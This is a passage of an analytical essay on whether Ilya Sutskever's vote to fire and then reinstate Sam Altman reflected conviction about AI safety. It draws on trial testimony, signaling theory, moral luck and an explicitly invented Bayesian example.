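It is also unclear which conviction SSI reflects. When Molo asked in the deposition what the company was for, Sutskever replied, "To do a new and different kind of research." Asked what that meant, he said he had "a new idea of how to do things" and wanted to try it out. He didn't mention safety in either answer. This is weak evidence, since he was guarding trade secrets and answered most questions as briefly as he could. But a scientist who mainly wanted to test a big idea would have founded much the same company.

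Critics of SSI can point out that OpenAI began as a safer alternative to Google, and that former OpenAI leaders then founded Anthropic as a safer alternative to OpenAI. Each new laboratory competes for the same chips and researchers, and gives the others a reason to hurry. In 2019 Sutskever signed a promise that OpenAI would merge with a like-minded organisation rather than race it, but in 2024 he started SSI as a rival to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

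Some people object to the product itself, superintelligence. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, predicts human extinction if anyone builds it with anything like today's understanding. If the researchers are right, good intentions don't help much, and a laboratory that aims straight for superintelligence is especially dangerous. Sutskever would presumably agree that today's understanding is inadequate and say that this is why SSI is looking for a new approach. He might add that others will build superintelligence whatever he does, so it is better if somebody careful gets there first.

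Whether that answer is any good depends on SSI's methods, which almost nobody outside the company has seen. The secrecy also hurts safety if SSI has learned how to make AI safer, because OpenAI and Google can't use unpublished work. A company worried mainly about safety could publish its safety research and keep the rest secret, though the two may be hard to separate because SSI's founders treat safety and capability as problems to solve together. Still, the lack of a single safety paper in more than two years is a better argument against SSI than its existence as a competitor. With 50 people and no model, it can't have sped up the race much yet, though ten times the computing power may change that.

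### What he now thinks of the firing

Sutskever has assessed the firing twice under oath, in the deposition of October 2025 and at the trial on 11 May 2026. He criticized the directors for rushing, for being inexperienced, and for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good". He also concluded that second-hand knowledge "can be very useful" but is "an invitation for further investigation".

The first three are complaints about a board on which Sutskever had one vote of four, though he tended to describe it as if he weren't a member. He was mainly responsible only for the last, because he had passed on Murati's stories without checking them. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was harsher, telling the same court that the firing was "amateur city" and that he had never got a clear account of what Altman had been less than candid about.

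All of these regrets are about how the board fired Altman. Sutskever could wish it had acted more slowly, with better lawyers and firmer evidence, and still think that Altman had to go. He doesn't seem to have said in either place that he wished the board had kept Altman. At the trial he still defended his support for the firing on the grounds that OpenAI's executives had lacked correct information.

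According to WIRED's headline, Sutskever stands by his role, which goes a little further than his testimony. Molo asked whether the memo's accusation of lying was "clearly your view at the time", in 2023, and Sutskever said it was. He does not seem to have said whether he would vote the same way today, and he had, after all, voted to bring Altman back.

Sutskever's method and aim are also not entirely separate. Hiring better lawyers would not have changed whether Altman deserved to be fired, but checking the evidence might have changed whether Sutskever thought so. If he accepts that he should have investigated further, he ought to be somewhat less sure of his conclusion. For example, by his own account, he never really knew whether Altman supported a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo.

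### Saints and politicians

In the deposition Sutskever also said he thought that, with very few exceptions, the person who ends up in charge of AGI would be someone "very good with the way of power", and that the choice would be "a lot like choosing between different politicians". When Eddy asked why, Sutskever said, "That's how the world seems to work." He thought it was very hard, though not impossible, for someone people would describe as a saint to end up in charge, and that it was worth trying.

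This is a gloomier view than the one implied by firing Altman. There is much less point in removing a chief executive for manipulating people if his replacement will probably be good at it too. The view doesn't make Altman's conduct irrelevant, since voters often choose between flawed politicians, some much worse than others. But it suggests that Sutskever had come to expect less from a change of leader.

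He introduced the opinion with "Right now, my view is", so he may not have held it in November 2023. It would be a natural lesson from that week, when Altman was back in five days and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. He gave this opinion three months after becoming chief executive of SSI, which wants to build superintelligence. If he is right about who succeeds, SSI will probably lose unless he becomes better at power than he was in 2023.

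### His interests as a witness

At the trial Sutskever disclosed that his stake in OpenAI's for-profit arm was worth about $7bn. WIRED put the value of the company at $850bn, so he owned a little under 1% of it. He was one of its largest known individual shareholders, though Brockman's shares were worth more, at around $30bn.

Musk's lawyers asked to treat Sutskever as a hostile witness because of his stake, which would have let them question him more aggressively. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused but gave both sides extra leeway because of his "unique position". Sutskever supported Musk's claim that Altman was the wrong person to lead a company that might create AGI. He also helped OpenAI by testifying that Musk had never negotiated any special promises when he funded the charity, and that becoming a for-profit was the consensus way to raise enough money.

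His shares matter most to the second part. Musk attacked the for-profit arm in his lawsuit, and Sutskever held $7bn of shares in it. But Sutskever had argued for outside investment in 2019, long before the lawsuit, and he seems to believe the argument. When the judge asked what more computing power had done for OpenAI, he compared it to "the difference between an ant and a cat" and added, "If there's no funding, there is no big computer." Two months later he took money from Nvidia to get computing power for SSI.

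In the deposition, Sutskever said he had received no bills for his legal fees and assumed that OpenAI was paying them, "because I don't know who else it would be". Companies often cover such costs for former executives. It is odd that a billionaire didn't know who was paying, but he also said he had not discussed the lawsuit or his testimony with anyone at OpenAI.

Sutskever's relations with Altman and Brockman could have biased him the other way. A lawyer for OpenAI told the court that Sutskever had been estranged from both since the firing, despite attempts to make up. In October 2025 Sutskever said he had last spoken to Altman perhaps ten months or a year earlier, and to Brockman about fifteen months earlier. He also ran a competing company. Still, he said much less against Altman than a bitter man could have, though probably more than he would have if he had cared only about his shares.

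## What the two reactions can show about conviction

An observer has to infer what Hinton and Sutskever believe about AI safety from what they say and do. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when this kind of inference succeeds. Employers can see an applicant's education but not their ability. Spence asked when education would reveal ability even if it taught the applicant nothing useful.

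In his simplest example, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and less able workers are worth 1. A unit of education costs an able worker 0.5, counting effort as well as money, and costs a less able worker 1. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units costs an able worker 0.75 and a less able worker 1.5, so the extra 1 in pay is worth it only for the able worker. Employers who treat education as a sign of ability will then be right.

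Education is a costly signal in this example, meaning an act that shows observers a person has some quality because it would cost too much for someone without it. The cost has to differ between the two groups. If a unit cost everyone 0.5, everyone would buy enough education and employers would learn nothing from it. Similarly, even a very painful act doesn't show a person's convictions if someone without them would have done the same.

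Hinton risked very little by praising the firing. He had no vote, no job at OpenAI and no share in the consequences, so someone who only mildly disapproved of Altman could have said the same thing. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a statement can be informative even when the speaker risks nothing by making it, provided he has little reason to mislead, and Hinton had no obvious reason to fake his opinion. But his remark is weak evidence about the firing because he didn't know what had happened on the board. Losing a job over the remark would have proved how strongly he felt about Altman, but he would have known no more about why four directors voted as they did.

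Sutskever suffered much more for his vote, which damaged his friendships with Altman and Brockman and put his shares at risk. Three days later he contradicted himself in public and signed a letter that called him and his fellow directors incompetent. But only the consequences he foresaw can show how much he was willing to risk for his beliefs, and he had expected the staff not to feel strongly about the firing. He would also have run the same risks whether he voted out of anger about being lied to or out of fear of superintelligence.

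Sutskever's reversal is even harder to interpret, because he probably had more to lose by holding out. Nearly the whole staff was threatening to leave. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup," according to Piedmont Exedra. A safety researcher, a loyal friend and a worried shareholder would all have had reasons to give in. Economists use the term pooling for cases where people of different types all do the same thing, so an observer can't tell them apart. Sutskever's later actions, taken under less pressure, are better evidence of his convictions.

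### Regretting a choice and regretting its result

On the day he won the Nobel Prize, Hinton made a distinction about his own regret that is also useful for understanding Sutskever. A journalist had asked about his earlier statement that he regretted some of his life's work. According to Scienceline's *Nobel Prize in Physics goes to two AI innovators* (2024), Hinton said that some regret is guilt, because "you did something you knew you shouldn't have done", while other regret concerns something "you would do again in the same circumstances" even though it may turn out badly. He said his own regret was about how things might turn out.

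He repeated this in December, during the week of the Nobel ceremonies, but added that he wished he had "thought about safety earlier", as CKPGToday's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reported. He had always assumed that superintelligence was a long way off. His own case doesn't fit the distinction perfectly, because he doesn't feel guilty and says he would do the same research again, but thinks he overlooked something at the time.

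The philosopher Bernard Williams described a related feeling in his 1976 paper "Moral Luck". He imagined a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. A bystander will be sorry that it happened, but the driver will be sorry in a different way because he was the one driving. He will probably want to make up for it somehow, even though nobody blames him. Williams called this agent-regret. A person can feel it without having done wrong and without wishing, all things considered, that he had acted differently.

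Sutskever's post of 20 November fits this description fairly well. He regretted his own participation, said he had never intended harm and promised to help repair the damage. A bystander could have regretted the week's events, but not his own part in them. Sutskever didn't write that he had known the firing was wrong, so the post shows no sign of guilt in Hinton's sense.

The comparison with the blameless driver fails in one respect, because Sutskever later admitted that second-hand information should have led to further investigation. Thomas Nagel's reply to Williams includes a case closer to Sutskever's. Nagel's driver has failed to get his brakes checked. He will blame himself if that contributes to the child's death, but he would have had little to blame himself for if no child had stepped into the road. Sutskever was similarly careless in not checking the stories in his memo. However,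 it isn't clear that the unchecked stories caused the revolt. The staff complained that they had seen no evidence at all, so they weren't reacting to flaws in the memo.

Sutskever's later statements are a rough test of what he regretted. If he regretted the damage to OpenAI, his regret should have eased once the company was safe. If he thought he had been wrong to want Altman gone, the company's recovery would not have resolved his regret, and he would have had good reason to admit the mistake later. He was overjoyed when Altman returned and the staff stayed. In 2025 and 2026 he criticised how the board had acted but still defended his reasons for supporting the firing. His statements therefore fit regret about the result, and later some regret about the method, much better than regret about the aim.

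### Did his conviction give way?

Sutskever may have voted to fire Altman for reasons that had little to do with why he later changed his mind, so more than one of the explanations people have offered could be correct. The harshest explanation is that he acted for the sake of AI safety and then abandoned the cause when it became unpopular.

If so, he had no particular reason to return to it afterwards. He could have done ordinary research at OpenAI or taken a very large salary at a competitor. Instead, he founded SSI a month after leaving OpenAI. At the trial, he still described the Superalignment team's work as the most important for the long term.

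Sutskever's farewell message is the best evidence that he had given up on restraining OpenAI. In May 2024, he vouched for the safety of the company's future work under Altman. But he may have written that out of politeness, and he was about to start a company whose only stated purpose was safety.

A permanent loss of conviction fits Sutskever's later career poorly, but a temporary failure to act on his convictions is much harder to rule out. People often act against their beliefs for a few days because everyone around them is furious, without giving those beliefs up. If this happened to Sutskever, he would have kept the same beliefs after that weekend, which is consistent with his later conduct. This explanation also assumes that he voted to remove Altman because of safety, and the evidence for that is thin.

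### Keeping the staff away from Microsoft

A more sympathetic explanation is that Sutskever's conviction never wavered. On this reading, he wanted AI to be safe, saw that OpenAI was about to break up, and decided that the world would be more dangerous if the company's researchers scattered.

Rosie Campbell's testimony shows that at least one safety researcher at OpenAI reasoned in this way. She worked there from 2021 to 2024, and by her last year was on the AGI Readiness Team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. According to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she told the jury she signed the staff letter only because she feared OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would be even less committed to safety. She had understood that Altman's return was the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate".

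The letter she signed demanded that the whole board resign, and Piedmont Exedra reported her concern that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced. So she helped remove overseers whose experience she valued, because she thought losing the company to Microsoft would be worse.

Campbell was describing her motives two and a half years later, as a witness for Musk, when she had an obvious reason to play down her support for Altman. But her other conduct makes her believable. She left OpenAI at the end of 2024, when it was dissolving her team, because she saw no other job there that would let her do the work she wanted. In April 2025, as Goldman (2025) reported, she was one of twelve former employees who filed a brief in Musk's case. Another of the twelve pointed out that damage to the value of OpenAI's equity could substantially affect their own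 finances. For anyone in that position, joining the brief was some evidence of sincerity, since a person who cared mainly about the money would have kept quiet. Campbell also told the court that Musk's company xAI probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, even though Musk's side had called her.

Her testimony shows that a signature on the letter isn't reliable evidence of weak conviction, but it doesn't establish that Sutskever signed for the same reason. If he had, he would probably have worried about where the staff would go. There was reason to worry, since Satya Nadella testified that he had tried to hire Altman and Brockman and to stop them from starting another AI company or working for Google or xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. But Sutskever said he had not known about Microsoft's plans at first. In the testimony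 that reporters quoted, he spoke of OpenAI being destroyed and did not say that its researchers would do more dangerous work elsewhere.

Sutskever should also have welcomed any plan that kept the researchers together under people who took safety seriously. A merger with Anthropic might have done that, but he was very unhappy about the idea.

Sutskever's objection to merging with Anthropic may have had nothing to do with its safety record, because he seems to dislike mergers in general. Reuters reported that he was "not excited" about combining OpenAI with another company, and according to Courthouse News, he told the court that an earlier idea of joining OpenAI to Musk's Tesla "would kill a dream". But if he preferred an independent OpenAI even to a safety-minded merger, he valued its independence for its own sake.

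Sutskever also told the jury, "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure," as Wang reported. Wang contrasted the remark with Musk's complaint about stealing a charity, so Sutskever was more likely defending OpenAI's decision to make room for investors than saying he had put the mission first that weekend.

Sutskever could plausibly have reversed himself for the sake of safety, and Campbell's example makes this more plausible. But nothing Sutskever is known to have said directly supports it, and his reaction to the Anthropic proposal is some evidence against it.

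### A vote about honesty

If Sutskever fired Altman mainly for lying and poor management, his reversal wasn't a retreat on safety. This explanation fits what happened: his memo consisted mostly of complaints about how Altman treated people, he expressed regret for the firing without saying anything about the dangers of AI, and he went on working on those dangers afterwards.

McCauley's testimony is helpful because the public has seen only parts of the memo, and she was one of the three directors who received it. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reported that she recalled "dozens of pages of examples of different chaotic events" that had resulted from Altman's behaviour or lies. McCauley cared about safety and had every reason to say so if the memo was full of warnings about dangerous models. She also testified that Altman had been dishonest about the need to review GPT-4 Turbo before its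 launch in India.

Piedmont Exedra provides one piece of evidence to the contrary, reporting that Sutskever's memo accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". If those words were in the memo, he had connected his complaints with safety before the vote, not just at the trial. But Reuters and WIRED both quote very similar words from his testimony, where he was talking about "any grand goal". The local reporter may have mixed up the memo and the testimony. Even if the phrase is from the memo, Sutskever was objecting to the environment that Altman's lies created, and safe AGI was one of the things it would hinder.

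Microsoft's executives, trying to work out that weekend what had happened, also suspected a falling-out. *The fate of civilization is at stake* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces the opening of a message that Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, sent to colleagues on the Sunday morning. He wrote that Sutskever had been "increasingly at odds" with Altman about several things. Nadella later told the court that the directors never gave him clear answers and that there may have been some "jealousies". Both men were guessing from outside, and Microsoft had a large investment to protect, so neither remark deserves much weight. At most, they show that Altman's biggest business partner didn't immediately think of a dispute about dangerous technology.

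Like McCauley, David Schizer tied honesty to safety in his testimony. Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk, said that a charity's board can't accept a false claim that a model needs no safety review, even if the model turns out to be safe. He was assuming facts that Musk's lawyers still had to prove, but his point shows how a director could treat a lie about safety as grounds for dismissal without believing that anyone was in danger. Most of the lies that Sutskever is known to have listed were about people and jobs, however, so Schizer's point applies to only a small part of Sutskever's case.

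The best-supported motives for the vote are concerns about Altman's honesty and management. If Sutskever wasn't mainly defending AI safety on Friday, his change of position on Monday is weak evidence of how much he cared about it.

### Friends, money and OpenAI itself

Sutskever may have reversed himself for personal reasons. If he couldn't bear to lose his friends, he would have had good reason to address Altman in his statement, perhaps with an apology, and to try hard to restore the friendship. He mentioned only harm to the company. He and his friends later tried to make up, without success. His affection for them could still have weighed on him that Monday, before he knew how things would end, but there is little evidence that it did.

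The financial explanation is harder to test. Reuters reported that Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $5bn in November 2025 and about $7bn six months later, but its value in 2023 isn't public. His conduct that week is equally consistent with concern for his shares and concern for OpenAI.

Sutskever's later conduct doesn't settle this either. He criticised Altman in court while holding $7bn of OpenAI's shares, and his willingness to put their value at risk may be a sign of honesty, but he was also under oath and could have been punished for lying. His refusal to sell SSI to Meta suggests that he doesn't take every large sum on offer, but that was a choice between money and a new project. It is weaker evidence of how he felt in 2023, when he faced losing both his fortune and the company he had helped to build.

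Sutskever's attachment to OpenAI explains more than friendship or money does. It would account for his dislike of all the mergers, his promise to reunite the company and his joy when it survived. "I simply cared for it," he told the court, in WIRED's account. This tie was also personal, but it was to an institution he had joined because of its mission. He may not have known how much of his loyalty was to OpenAI and how much was to its purpose. Money may also have been a motive, but friendship alone seems unlikely to have been enough.

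### What Hinton was praising

Hinton's remark is easier to explain, because he faced no crisis and no pressure. If it was a considered judgement of Altman, we would expect him to have made the same criticism at other times, with reasons, and without reporters to amuse.

He had done so four months earlier, in June 2024, when he told Bloomberg that people interested in safety, like Sutskever, had wanted to spend significant resources on it, while "people interested in profits like Sam Altman didn't" (reported by Fortune). He also brought up OpenAI unprompted in the phone interview he gave in the middle of the night, just after hearing about the prize. When the interviewer asked what would reduce the dangers of AI, Hinton replied that governments could force big companies to spend more on safety research, so that "companies like OpenAI can't just put safety research on the back burner" (Nobel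 Prize Outreach). By then he evidently regarded OpenAI as the standard example of the problem. He had a settled view of Altman's priorities, though it wasn't necessarily well informed.

Pride in a former student and a liking for jokes may explain why Hinton made the remark while thanking his students, and why he picked out Sutskever and not the other three directors. They don't explain why he made the same complaint about Altman on occasions when he wasn't thanking anyone.

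Hinton also almost certainly judged the firing without knowing what was in Sutskever's memo. The memo was still secret when he made his remark in October 2024, and he said the following June that Sutskever had told him nothing about events inside the company. If he had known, he would probably have mentioned lying, or executives being set against each other, at least once. Instead he has talked about safety spending and profits, which people outside OpenAI had been discussing since Leike resigned.

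This bears on how Hinton understood Sutskever, but it doesn't undermine his view of Altman, which he based on other things. In his comment to Bloomberg, Hinton put the two men in opposite camps, one for safety and one for profit. He may not have been talking about the vote, but someone who saw them that way would naturally assume that Sutskever fired Altman over safety. If Hinton assumed this, he credited his student with a motive that the memo only weakly supports.

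### A worked example with invented numbers

Hinton jokingly calculated whether his Nobel Prize in Physics was real, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*. He put the chance that someone who is really a psychologist would win it at one in two million, and the chance of winning it in his own dream at one in two, so he concluded that he was a million times more likely to be dreaming. The joke works because he compared only how well each explanation predicted the news and left out how likely he was to be dreaming before the phone rang.

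The full method, known as Bayes' rule, starts with the odds before the evidence and multiplies them by the ratio of the two predictions. One can apply it to Sutskever's conviction, so long as nobody mistakes the result for a measurement. **All the probabilities below are invented.**

Suppose that, before considering the regret, the odds are even that Sutskever's commitment to AI safety was intact after that weekend rather than weakened. Suppose also that he would publicly regret the firing with probability 0.6 if his commitment was intact and 0.9 if it was weakened. In 100 such cases, his commitment would be intact in 50, and he would express regret in 30 of those. He would also express regret in 45 of the 50 cases where it was weakened. His commitment would therefore be intact in 30 of the 75 cases with regret, or 40%. The regret lowers the estimate only from 50% to 40%, because he would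 probably have expressed regret either way.

The estimate also depends on how an observer interprets the founding of SSI. Someone impressed by the company's name, its refusal to sell early products and the rejection of Meta's offer might say that Sutskever was 2.5 times as likely to found it if his conviction was intact. The odds of 2 to 3 then become 5 to 3, and the estimate rises to 62.5%. Someone who sees SSI mainly as an ambitious scientist's chance to try a new idea might say 1.2 times, which makes the odds 2.4 to 3 and the estimate about 44%. The two observers end up on opposite sides of 50% even though they agree about everything that happened in November 2023.

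Campbell's testimony would affect a different number. If committed safety researchers had good reasons to want Altman back, public regret is less surprising from a man whose conviction was intact. Raising that probability from 0.6 to 0.8 gives these results:

| Chance of regret if conviction was intact | After the regret alone | If SSI is 2.5 times likelier | If SSI is 1.2 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
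| 0.6 | 40% | 62.5% | 44% |
| 0.8 | 47% | 69% | 52% |

The change moves the estimate by about seven points, while choosing between the two views of SSI moves it by 17 or 18. With the original figures, the estimate returns above even odds only if SSI is more than 1.5 times as likely with intact conviction as without it, so the argument depends mostly on whether that is true.

Sutskever's regret also has to be factored into the ratio for SSI. After that November, he had lost his board seat and was estranged from the people running OpenAI, so he had reasons unrelated to safety for starting his own company. His decision to leave and found a laboratory should therefore count for little. Choices that a less committed founder would probably not have made should count for more, such as going without revenue for years when he could have sold a chatbot. Even those are ambiguous while investors are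 willing to pay for the wait. The higher number would be much better justified if SSI held back a finished model because its safety work had fallen behind, and the delay hurt the company.
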